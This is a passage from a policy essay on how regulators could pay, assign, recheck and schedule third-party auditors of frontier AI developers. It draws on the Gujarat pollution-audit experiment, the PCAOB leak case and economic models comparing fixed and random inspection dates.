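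Publishing the log immediately could increase violations. Dilmé and Garrett find that when inspections are frequent, disclosing them increases offending overall, because firms then know when the regulator is idle. In the example with a start-up cost of 10, suppose the auditor values next period's payoff at 90 per cent of this period's. Developers who see only convictions never violate more than about 15 per cent of the time, while those who see every inspection violate 30 per cent of the time after each idle period. Disclosure could still lower their average if idle periods were rare, and Dilmé and Garrett do not settle the comparison for infrequent inspections. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* likewise finds that the extra deterrence from a monitor's wish to learn disappears when offenders see the same data.

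Publicity also affects the auditor's incentives. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2023), in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency*, find that concern for its reputation motivates a monitor more strongly when that reputation is middling, and that verifiable disclosure by the regulator destroys this incentive. Disclosing after a random delay, or disclosing noisy information, works better. The developer under audit already knows who has visited it, so secrecy can only keep the information from other developers. A regulator could read the log as auditors update it and publish it after a random delay. If an auditor stopped visiting, the regulator could then replace it before other developers learned of the gap.

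## Paying, assigning and rechecking auditors

A second auditor who repeats some of the work can show whether the first hid a finding, which a log of audits can't do. Every recheck uses money and staff that could have gone into an ordinary audit, so the regulator needs to know which deters more violations. The answer depends on how many rechecks it takes to make an auditor refuse a bribe.

### When a bribe stops paying

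Suppose an auditor has found a violation and the developer offers money for silence. The developer will pay up to the full penalty, since that is what silence saves. The auditor will want at least enough to cover the risk that a recheck exposes the hidden finding. If exposure punishes only the auditor, no bribe suits both sides when

recheck rate × chance of exposure × auditor's loss ≥ developer's penalty.

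The recheck rate is the probability that a second auditor tests a clean report. Suppose the developer faces a penalty of 100, a corrupt auditor loses 500 if exposed, and a recheck has a 0.8 chance of exposing it. The auditor then loses 400 on average per recheck, so a rate of 0.25 is enough to deter bribery. If the auditor has only 100 to lose, its average loss per recheck is 80, and the developer can offer a bribe of 90 that leaves both better off even if the regulator rechecks every report.

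Much of what an auditor can lose is future income. An auditor that earns 50 a year more from auditing than it could elsewhere, and expects to continue for ten years, loses 500 if the regulator bars it. Good pay therefore helps prevent bribery, but only if rechecks put that pay at risk. The Illinois act sets no penalty for auditors, so a corrupt one would mainly risk its reputation. Audit firms are also much smaller than frontier developers, so a penalty large enough to deter the developer may exceed everything its auditor owns.

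The regulator can do better by also penalising the developer when a recheck exposes the finding. A bribe then gives the developer only a chance of escaping the penalty, so the developer will pay less. If the auditor has 500 at stake, the necessary recheck rate falls from 0.25 to 0.21. If the auditor has 100 at stake, a rate of 0.63 is now enough, because the developer would pay at most 50 and the auditor would want at least 50.

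If a recheck costs as much as an audit, rechecking is cheaper than auditing more often when auditors are fairly corrupt, and slightly more expensive when most are honest. Suppose half of all findings reach the regulator (an integrity of 0.5) and the developer must pay a bribe of 30 to suppress each of the others. Deterring the violation without rechecks then takes 0.62 audits per period. If rechecks stop the bribery, 0.4 audits are enough, and rechecking a quarter of them brings the total to 0.5 visits. At an integrity of 0.8, auditing more often takes only 0.47 visits. The two approaches break even at an integrity of about 0.71. A regulator that doesn't know how honest its auditors are can find out from the rechecks.

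Rechecks are more efficient when an auditor stays silent without being bribed, a case that critics of frontier AI auditing worry about. An auditor protecting a contract worth 40 weighs the risk of exposure against 40, not against the developer's penalty of 100. A recheck rate of 0.1 is then enough, for a total of 0.44 visits. Relying on more frequent audits instead would take 0.5 visits at integrity 0.8 and 1.33 at integrity 0.3. The regulator could remove this motive without any rechecks by giving the developer no say over the contract.

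### Collusion and planted violations

Jean Tirole began the formal study of such bargains in 1986, with a model of an employer, a worker and a supervisor whom the worker can bribe. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) applies the idea to auditors, whose reports shareholders use to decide how to pay or punish a manager. In its model, internal auditors are free but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager can offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Similarly, in the condition above, doubling the penalty to 200 doubles the necessary recheck rate to 0.5. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence is not desirable, even when punishments have no limit.

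Preventing all collusion may not be worth the cost either. In Kofman and Lawarree's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), some auditors are honest and some are not, and the employer can't tell them apart. To stop the dishonest ones from taking bribes, the employer has to reward every auditor for refusing, including those who would have refused anyway. But if it tolerates bribery, the dishonest auditors weaken deterrence. A regulator whose auditors have an integrity of 0.8 has the same problem with rechecks, because four out of five rechecks will test an auditor who told the truth.

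Someone must also make sure the second auditor does the work. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes monitors responsible for monitoring, even when checking is costly and nobody else sees what they observe. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, explain that the employer changes something at random under this contract and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly arrange for a few false entries in an AI developer's log of who has copied a model's weights. An auditor that failed to report them would be careless or dishonest, and either would justify withholding its fee. But somebody at the developer would probably have to help plant the entries, and could warn the auditor.

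### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues also carried out the most direct field test of auditors' incentives, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the factory's air and water pollution and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The rules limited each audit team to 15 factories a year and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports.

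The factories, the auditors and the board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The number of audit visits stayed the same, but the auditors' incentives changed in four ways:

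- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically ten days later. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
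- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The table uses Duflo and colleagues' estimates to compare the auditors' readings with the rechecks for both groups.

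| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

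"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors put nearly three-quarters of particle readings in this range, where a factory appears compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

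Factories in the new system responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (2018), a case study by the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

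The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Accurate reports mainly deterred the violations that the board was ready to punish. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

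### Which of the changes worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced three of the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, whatever the rechecks find. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work will invent readings. A well-paid auditor whom nobody rechecks can keep the extra money or return it to the factory.

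The evidence is somewhat better for pay linked to accuracy, which began a year later. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the accuracy bonus started. Nothing similar happened at factories under the old system. This comparison over time is weaker than a randomised one, since something else could have changed at the new year. There is also tentative evidence for rechecks. After a surprise recheck at a factory under the old system, its auditor's firm reported more accurately at other factories under that system.

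Higher fees alone probably did little. Audit firms that worked in both systems had the extra income whichever factory they were auditing, but they reported more honestly only in the new system. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who studied hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires and found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

The sums were too small to satisfy the condition for bribe-proof auditing. An auditor who fell from the best-paid group to the worst lost 17,500 rupees per audit, whereas a badly polluting factory could have its electricity cut off by the board, so it could have offered an attractive bribe. An auditor might also have feared being struck off, but the experiment set no such punishment. False reports still fell so much that most of them were probably motivated by smaller gains, such as saving the cost of laboratory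 tests or keeping a client. Meeting the condition guarantees that no bribe will work, but a regulator can improve reporting a great deal without meeting it.

The same researchers also tested more frequent inspections by the board at the same time, though they didn't test better incentives against more audits. In a report on the research grant, reproduced by Grantome, they call improvements through inspection costly because the board had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up. They tentatively estimate that the new audit system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, but caution that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

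### After the experiment

The board adopted most of the new system across Gujarat in 2015. According to J-PAL, factories paid a fixed price and new software assigned auditors automatically, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials could influence the choice. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, says that academic auditors were to recheck the work. The board was still assigning auditors at random for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

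*Other important issues* (2022), a chapter by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, later found the scheme working poorly. It examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those got the calculation wrong. Some air readings didn't match those from the board's own inspections or from continuous monitors. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures, and it did not publish the reports. The number of industrial plants it supervised had more than tripled in twelve years, while the state had cut the board's approved posts from 728 to 513, of which 105 were vacant.

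These findings show that random assignment can continue for years while a regulator stops following up on what auditors send it. They don't show that false reporting had returned. The 26 reports covered industries such as power, cement and refining as well as textiles, and the missing totals may reflect poor instructions, since the state's limits apply to concentrations. Duflo and colleagues had measured the effects for only two years, and warned that the effects might weaken, for example if the recheckers began to collude with the auditors.

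India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment a national rule. Under its *Environment Audit Rules*, the government can permanently bar an auditor who conceals facts. The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines. They also refer in several places to auditors hired by the company itself, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

### Bounties and vigilant rewards

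The Gujarat bonus rewarded accurate readings, whether or not they revealed a violation. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses an evolutionary model to show how paying auditors for each violation they catch can undermine AI auditing, though it may seem more efficient because the regulator pays only for results.

In the model, a careful auditor spends 1 more on staff and tools than a careless one and catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6. A careless auditor catches nobody. Companies compete in pairs to develop a new AI capability, and skipping safety work makes them faster. Each company sees whether its auditor is careful, and its strategy is to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the auditor is careful.

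Under a bounty, the government pays the auditor only for catching unsafe companies. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, it pays every auditor but withdraws the payment from one that let an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn the following amounts.

| Companies' strategy | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
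| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. A careful auditor makes such companies behave safely, so it catches no one and collects no bounty. However large the bounty, careless auditors earn more, and other auditors copy them. In the simulations, nearly all auditors became careless, and companies behaved as if there were no auditors. With vigilant rewards, careful auditors earn more in this row because they keep their payment and careless ones lose it, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being careful, which is 1.

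Vigilant rewards do not keep every auditor careful. If all companies are safe, a careless auditor has nothing to miss and keeps the whole 1.2, so carelessness spreads until unsafe companies reappear. If all companies are unsafe, being careful isn't worthwhile either, because the auditor must catch both companies in a pair to keep its payment. A payment above about 2.8 would solve this second problem. Bova and colleagues prefer a lower one, because highly paid auditors would also slow down projects whose benefits exceed their risks. This objection is weaker when an accident would mainly harm outsiders, and in that case larger payments do better in the same simulations.

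Bounties have other disadvantages that aren't in the model. They tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations, and they set auditors against safety staff inside the companies, who might otherwise help them. Bova and colleagues also warn that reputation can act as a bounty. If auditors win future work mainly by exposing violations, an auditor whose clients behave well will look unproductive.

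The model covers poor auditing, not bribery. Careless auditors in the model have no findings to hide, and the government always learns when an auditor has missed an unsafe company. If the government learned this only some of the time, a careless auditor would usually keep its reward. For companies that are safe only under careful auditors, the payment would then have to exceed the cost of being careful divided by the chance that the government spots a miss. With a recheck rate of 0.25 and a 0.8 chance that a recheck exposes a miss, the government would spot one miss in five, so the payment would have to exceed five times the cost of being careful, instead of just that cost. Vigilant rewards therefore need rechecks as much as penalties for bribery do, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a government would need to be able to monitor AI companies itself.

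### Changing the auditor

Replacing the auditor after a set time, known as rotation, limits how familiar auditors and clients can become. A new auditor may be less friendly with the staff, or may notice things the previous one had stopped seeing.

Rotating auditors did not prevent false reporting under the old Gujarat system. Its rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the factory chose the next firm. Auditors therefore still had a reason to be known for leniency, and 29 per cent of readings were false reports of compliance. Rotation probably works better if someone other than the audited company chooses the replacement.

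A new auditor also has to learn how the client works. This could take months at an AI developer, because the auditor has to understand its training methods, computer security and internal rules. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where learning about the client is expensive, as in financial auditing.

Suppose a new auditor detects a violation with probability 0.3 in the first year and 0.5 in later years. Integrity starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 a year as the auditor gets to know the developer's staff. The chance that an audit exposes a violation is then 0.27 in the first year, 0.40 in the second, 0.35 in the third and 0.30 in the fourth. Changing auditors every three years gives the highest average, 0.34, compared with 0.27 for annual changes. If the work is so complicated that a new auditor detects only one violation in ten in the first year,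 changing every four years is best. The chance of exposure in the first year is then only 0.09, and a developer that knows the rotation dates could save its violations for that year. Keeping the old auditor on for that year would help.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Companies hire their own financial auditors. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress left this arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, to oversee the auditors. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates them and can fine them. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors mostly review the firm's files for selected audits, whereas the Gujarat colleges took new measurements. Reviewing files costs less and will reveal skipped work, but it may not reveal a finding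 that the auditor never wrote down.

Congress did not require companies to change audit firms, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, testified in favour of this. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform before theirs that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They cite evidence from credit ratings that payment matters. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

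*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields to draw lessons for auditing algorithms. It concludes that requiring audits achieves little by itself. Auditors also need independence in how they are chosen and paid, access to the systems they audit, clear standards, and rules about publishing the results. Every audit system surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, and nearly all had specific standards.

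Rechecks depend on clear standards, which are the weakest part of AI auditing. If two laboratories measure emissions from the same chimney with the same method, they should get similar results, so a large difference suggests that one of them is wrong or lying. But AI auditors might honestly disagree about whether a developer tested a model thoroughly enough. Raji and colleagues point to audits of companies' social and environmental conduct, where vague criteria can lead to certification without real scrutiny.

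Harsh penalties for auditors are also risky because honest auditors can disagree. If a recheck wrongly contradicts an honest auditor one time in ten, an auditor who is rechecked on a quarter of audits and loses 500 for each contradiction will lose an average of 12.5 per audit. Good auditors might leave or report every doubtful case to protect themselves. The Gujarat bonus avoided this problem by averaging many readings and varying the pay only moderately. A regulator of AI developers could begin by rechecking clear-cut facts, such as whether a test took place before a model's release or who had access to its weights.

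### When there are few auditors to choose from

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations have the skills to audit frontier AI developers, which makes each of the measures above harder to apply.

Random assignment gives less protection from familiarity when few auditors are qualified. With three qualified auditors, a developer has a one in three chance of getting the same one next year and a 70 per cent chance of getting it again within three years. With 34, the three-year chance falls to 9 per cent. Even with few auditors, random assignment would prevent a developer from dismissing one it disliked. But the developer could make the next visit unpleasant by delaying documents or interviews, so an auditor might still hesitate to offend it.

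The threat to bar a corrupt auditor is also less convincing. Barring one of three would remove a third of the country's capacity, so auditors know the regulator would be reluctant to do it. If they think the chance that it would is only one in five, a nominal loss of 500 becomes an expected loss of 100, and no recheck rate prevents bribery when the penalty falls only on the auditor. Fining auditors or suspending individual staff would be easier to carry out. Duflo and colleagues note that a concentrated market can give auditors stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but add that American experience shows this is not enough without oversight.

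In a small market, auditors who recheck a competitor's work this year may have their own work rechecked by that competitor next year. If they are lenient with each other and the chance of exposure falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the necessary recheck rate doubles to 0.5. If the chance of exposure falls below 0.2, even rechecking every report is not enough.

Gujarat avoided this exchange of favours by using engineering colleges, which never competed for the audits they rechecked. A public testing institute could do the same for AI if it took no paid work from developers. It would not need many staff, because with six developers, one audit each per year and a recheck rate of 0.25, it would carry out three rechecks every two years. Those rechecks might be enough to deter bribery, but they would be too few to estimate each audit firm's integrity. If three firms shared the audits equally, the institute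 would take about four years to recheck each of them twice.

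## Fixed or random audit dates: what the theory says

A regulator that can afford four audits a year of each developer still has to choose the dates. It could send the auditor on the first day of every quarter, or it could draw lots each morning with a 4 in 365 chance of an audit that day, which also gives four a year on average. The two schedules differ in their *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the next audit happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate is constant under the daily draw, but under quarterly dates it is zero until the scheduled day, when the audit is certain.

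| Four audits a year on average | Quarterly dates | Daily draw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit in the month after an audit | 0% | 28% |
| Chance of a visit in the third month after an audit, if none has come since | 100% | 28% |
| Average wait, starting from an arbitrary day | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Chance of a gap longer than six months | 0% | 13.5% |
| Chance of a gap longer than a year | 0% | 1.8% |

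Random dates can leave a developer unaudited for a long time, while quarterly dates limit the gap to three months. But with quarterly dates, the developer also knows that it won't be audited in the days after each visit.

The value of those safe days depends on how fast the developer can remove the traces of a violation. If it can do so in a month, it can violate for two months after each quarterly audit, remove the traces in the third and pass every time. If a violation gains it 20 per quarter, it gains about 13 per quarter at no risk, even though one audit per quarter is two and a half times the deterrence threshold of 0.4. Under the daily draw, the same three months would contain one audit on average. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 100, the developer would face a 39 per cent chance of exposure and an expected penalty of 39. If traces last longer than three months,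 the quarterly schedule has no safe days either, because the next audit can still find a violation committed the day after the last one.

### When an audit sees only current conduct

The classic argument for random dates assumes that violations leave no lasting traces. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) compares high-stakes school tests with police checks on speeding drivers. Police can't measure a driver's speed after the fact, so a speeding driver they miss has got away with it. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down only there.

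Random audit dates can deter more violations than announced dates, with the same average number of audits. Suppose that in each of ten periods a developer gains 20 from a violation, and that a violator who is audited faces an average penalty of 50. If the regulator announces five audit dates, the developer complies in those five periods and violates in the others. If every period instead has a 50 per cent chance of an audit, the expected penalty for a violation is 25, which exceeds the gain of 20, so the developer complies in all ten.

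With only three audits, random dates work less well than announced ones. A 30 per cent chance of an audit means an expected penalty of 15, so the developer violates in all ten periods, whereas announcing the three dates would have secured compliance in three periods. Lazear concluded that incentives should be concentrated where doing the right thing is hard. For students who find learning difficult, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover.

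The regulator can also concentrate audits without announcing exact dates. It could declare seven of the ten periods open to audit and give each of those a three in seven chance of being audited. The expected penalty is then 21, and the developer complies in seven periods instead of three. A regulator short of auditors could similarly name the commitments it may check this year and draw lots among them.

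### Incentives and information

Most audits cover more than the present moment. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely, and a change in quality lasts for a while. An inspection reveals the firm's current quality to the public. The firm earns more when its reputation is good, and there are no fines. The regulator commits to an inspection schedule that keeps the firm making full effort at all times.

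Effort today pays off only if the quality it produces survives until the next inspection. The firm therefore discounts a distant inspection twice, at the interest rate r and at the rate λ at which quality changes. If T is the time until the next inspection, the firm makes full effort as long as

average of e<sup>−(r + λ)T</sup> ≥ k(r + λ)/λ,

where k is the cost of effort. This must hold at every moment, including the day after an inspection.

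On a fixed schedule, the condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. As the next inspection approaches, the firm's incentive becomes stronger than it needs to be, and the excess is wasted. Random inspections with a constant hazard rate always keep the incentive at exactly the required strength. With the values from one of Varas and colleagues' illustrations (r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2, taking time in years), fixed inspections must come every 16.5 months, while random ones need to come only every 39 months on average.

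The answer changes if the regulator also wants the information for its own sake, for instance to steer pupils towards good schools. Under a random schedule, it sometimes inspects a firm again straight after an inspection, and learns little because quality has hardly had time to change. If incentives were no concern, the regulator would inspect whenever its uncertainty had grown enough to justify the cost, which produces regular dates.

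When both purposes matter, the best schedule may combine fixed and random dates. The firm gets a quiet period after each inspection. When that period ends, the regulator inspects with some probability. If it doesn't, it inspects at random from then on, at a constant hazard rate. The table uses the same values as before.

| Quiet period | Chance of an inspection at its end | Average gap between inspections |
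|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39 months |
| 6 months | 21% | 37 months |
| 12 months | 57% | 29 months |
| 16.5 months | 100% | 16.5 months |

A short quiet period costs very little here, and a long one gives up most of the savings from randomness.

Varas and colleagues find that random inspections are best when effort or inspections are expensive, or when quality lasts so briefly that a firm can raise it just for the inspection. Fixed dates are best when inspections are cheap or the firm needs little incentive, because the inspections the regulator wants for information already provide enough of one. They expect limited fines to favour fixed dates too. This is a reason to use fixed dates for AI developers, who face penalties as well as a loss of reputation, but only if the regulator would audit often enough anyway.

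### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

In both of these models, a developer's past conduct doesn't affect its incentive to behave well now, but under real audits it often does. An employee who has already falsified a record and expects the next audit to find it has less reason to be careful in the meantime. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) model this effect and reach a different conclusion about audit dates.

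A principal hires an agent for a long project. At each moment the agent privately works or shirks. Work can bring a breakthrough, such as a discovery, and shirking can bring a breakdown, such as an accident or a bank failure. Either one ends the project and the agent's income from it. Shirking may also leave permanent evidence that only an inspection can uncover. If an inspection finds any, the principal ends the project. The principal wants the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the agent working throughout.

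If inspections are perfect, they reveal any past shirking for certain. Their effect then depends on who still has an unfinished project when the inspector arrives, because finished projects aren't inspected.

Suppose first that work brings a breakthrough after a year on average, that shirking never causes a breakdown, and that working and shirking pay the same from day to day. The agent is tempted to shirk because a breakthrough would end the income. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, the principal can keep the agent working by inspecting every 11.4 months, or at random once a year on average. Although these rates are almost equal, an honest agent undergoes an average of 0.63 inspections before finishing under the fixed schedule and 1 under the random one. This is because an honest agent has a 61 per cent chance of finishing before the first fixed inspection, while an agent who has shirked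 is certain to still be there. Some random inspections come earlier, when most honest agents are still at work.

Suppose the job is to prevent breakdowns, as with a guard at a nuclear plant or a bank managing its risks. Working never ends the project, but shirking causes a breakdown after two and a half years on average. Because an agent loses the job after a breakdown, inspections are needed only if shirking is very tempting. Suppose, then, that shirking pays seven and a half times as much per year as working. Fixed inspections must then come every 2.2 years. By that time 58 per cent of shirkers have had a breakdown, so the inspection is too late to punish them, yet every honest agent still has to undergo it. Random inspections need to come only every four years on average, because some catch shirkers early.

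Only a constant hazard rate prevents the agent from learning anything by waiting. If the principal, because early inspections are so useful, planned to inspect either very soon or not for a very long time, then after a few months without an inspection the agent would know that none was coming soon and could start to shirk.

Ball and Knoepfle explain the mechanism by how shirking changes an agent's effective patience. When an agent stops working on an innovation, the project lasts longer, so a distant inspection matters more. A distant inspection matters less when an agent stops preventing breakdowns, because the project is likely to end sooner. The best schedule depends on two discount rates: the rate at which breakthroughs end an honest agent's project and the rate at which breakdowns end a shirker's. Fixed dates are best if the first rate is higher, and random dates are best if the second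 is.

When inspections are perfect and neither work nor shirking affects how long the project lasts, fixed and random dates can both be optimal. Unpredictability then has no advantage of its own, which is a problem for the earlier argument. Ball and Knoepfle infer that random dates were strictly better in earlier papers because of the kind of inspection those papers assumed.

### When evidence is patchy or disappears

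Audits of AI developers are far from perfect. In the more general version of the model, shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, and is more likely to do so the longer it lasts. An agent that has just passed an inspection will probably pass another the next day, even if it shirks in between. This gives the principal a reason to space inspections out, even when the job is to prevent breakdowns.

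The best schedule for such a job can then have the same three stages as in Varas and colleagues' model: a quiet period, a possible inspection at its end, and a constant hazard rate until the next inspection. If a year of shirking in the example above leaves evidence with probability 0.86, the quiet period lasts almost 11 months. The chance of an inspection at the end of it is 24 per cent, and the hazard rate after that is 0.36 per year.

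| Best schedule of each kind | Average gap between inspections |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 2.2 years |
| Constant hazard rate from the start | 2.8 years |
| Quiet period, then random | 3.0 years |

Most of the improvement comes from making the dates random at all, and the quiet period adds a little more.

Fixed dates are again better if inspections are imprecise enough. In this example, that happens when a year of shirking leaves evidence with a probability of about 0.43 or less, because letting evidence build up then matters more than surprise. Below 0.22, no schedule keeps the agent working, however frequent the inspections. Fixed dates are also better if shirking raises the risk of a breakdown only slightly.

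This complicates the usual advice that an auditor with weak tools should arrive unannounced. If the tools are weak because violations leave few lasting traces, it may be better to audit at regular intervals, when there is more to find.

The advice also holds if the developer can get rid of the traces quickly enough. Ball and Knoepfle consider evidence that disappears once the agent returns to work, and when it does so fast, a constant hazard rate without a quiet period is again the unique best schedule. In the example, with evidence appearing at the higher rate, this holds if the evidence lasts five months or less on average after the agent returns to work. However, the principal has to inspect more often. If evidence lasts one month, inspections have to take place about every seven months on average, instead of every 2.8 years.

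A regulator choosing audit dates would want to know how long each kind of violation stays visible. A missing test report may remain missing for years. A team that switches off its monitoring at night can switch it back on in minutes, and unless the logs record it, only an auditor who is there at the time will notice.

The two theories also seem to disagree about safety. Varas and colleagues cite aircraft checks as a sensible use of fixed dates, while Ball and Knoepfle recommend random dates for people whose job is to prevent accidents. The inspections serve different purposes. An aircraft part can wear out even if every mechanic is conscientious, and the regulator wants to know before it fails. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, honest workers never cause breakdowns, so an inspection can reveal only shirking. The dispute over audit schedules for AI developers is partly about whether their safety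 work resembles either case.

The best review date also depends on how large rewards can be. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an employer who can hold one review before a project ends and can't pay more than a set maximum. If the maximum is high, the employer does best to wait until the end and reward everything at once. If it is low, a review partway through helps, because the employer can reward past work with easier terms for the rest of the project, or punish poor work by ending the job. A very early review has almost no evidence to go on, and a very late one leaves the employer nothing to offer or withdraw. Making the date random can soften this trade-off.

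Illinois has a similar problem because it caps its fines for AI developers. If a finding hurts a developer mainly by delaying its next model, the worst time to audit is just after a release. That would be a reason to tie some audits to the release calendar, though none of the theoretical models above includes a release calendar.

### Selling the date

All of these models assume that the inspector comes when the schedule requires, tells nobody beforehand and reports what the inspection reveals. Dropping those assumptions changes the comparison between fixed and random dates. The consequences described below are inferences from the models, not published results.

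The dates of random audits are secret, so a dishonest auditor can sell them. If the auditor gives a month's notice of every random visit, the developer that needs a month to clean up can violate the rules whenever no visit is due within the next month, which is 72 per cent of the time. Under fixed quarterly dates, it could do so 67 per cent of the time. The leaked random schedule is slightly worse because random visits sometimes come close together, and one clean-up then covers both.

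With a gain of 20 per quarter, the warnings would be worth about 57 a year to the developer. They are also harder to detect than a bribe for silence. The auditor finds nothing and truthfully reports that, so it gets a perfect integrity score if integrity is measured by the share of findings it reports. A recheck a few days later would probably find nothing either.

Something similar happened in American accounting, although the secret was which audits the inspectors would examine, not when they would come. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had found nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected in 2013 deficient. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, a supervisor at the board then allegedly took confidential inspection material to a new job at KPMG. An inspector allegedly kept passing on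 more and then joined KPMG too, after which a third board employee leaked plans.

According to an SEC order, KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review and revise their files on the selected audits after the firm had issued its audit reports. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. The same people obtained the list again in 2017, but someone discovered the scheme. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The leakers had gone to work for the firm they had been inspecting, and AI evaluators who hope for jobs at frontier developers have only a few to choose from.

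A developer that can guess the audit date doesn't need anyone to leak it. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, find that partners in large audit firms can predict when their own firm's internal inspectors will come and which piece of work they will inspect. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, study American nursing homes, where unannounced inspections often follow a predictable pattern. An auditor who picks "random" dates by hand will tend to avoid holidays and is unlikely to return the week after a visit.

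Still, the risk of leaks is a limited objection to random dates, because at worst a leak leaves the regulator roughly as well off as a fixed schedule would. In the example, random dates allow less violation than fixed quarterly ones unless more than 93 per cent of auditors sell their dates. If evidence lasts for years, a month's notice does little to help a developer hide a violation under either schedule.

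### Audits that never took place

The stronger objection is that a random schedule can hide missed audits. If the regulator pays for four audits a year on random dates and the auditor carries out only one, the rate is 0.25 per quarter, well below the threshold of 0.4. But an honest auditor following a daily draw would also make one visit or none in 9 per cent of years, so the regulator can't prove from a single year that the auditor skipped visits. Over two years, an honest auditor would have a 1.4 per cent chance of making two visits or fewer. By then the developer, which knows how many visits it has had, may have inferred that the auditor is skipping them, as in Lukyanov's model of missed audits.

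A regulator using a fixed schedule notices the first missed visit the next day. This protects against an idle auditor and against a regulator that quietly stops paying. Varas and colleagues point out that it is easy to hold a regulator to fixed dates because everyone can see whether it has kept them. For random inspections, they suggest that a regulator overseeing many firms can promise to inspect a set share of them in every period.

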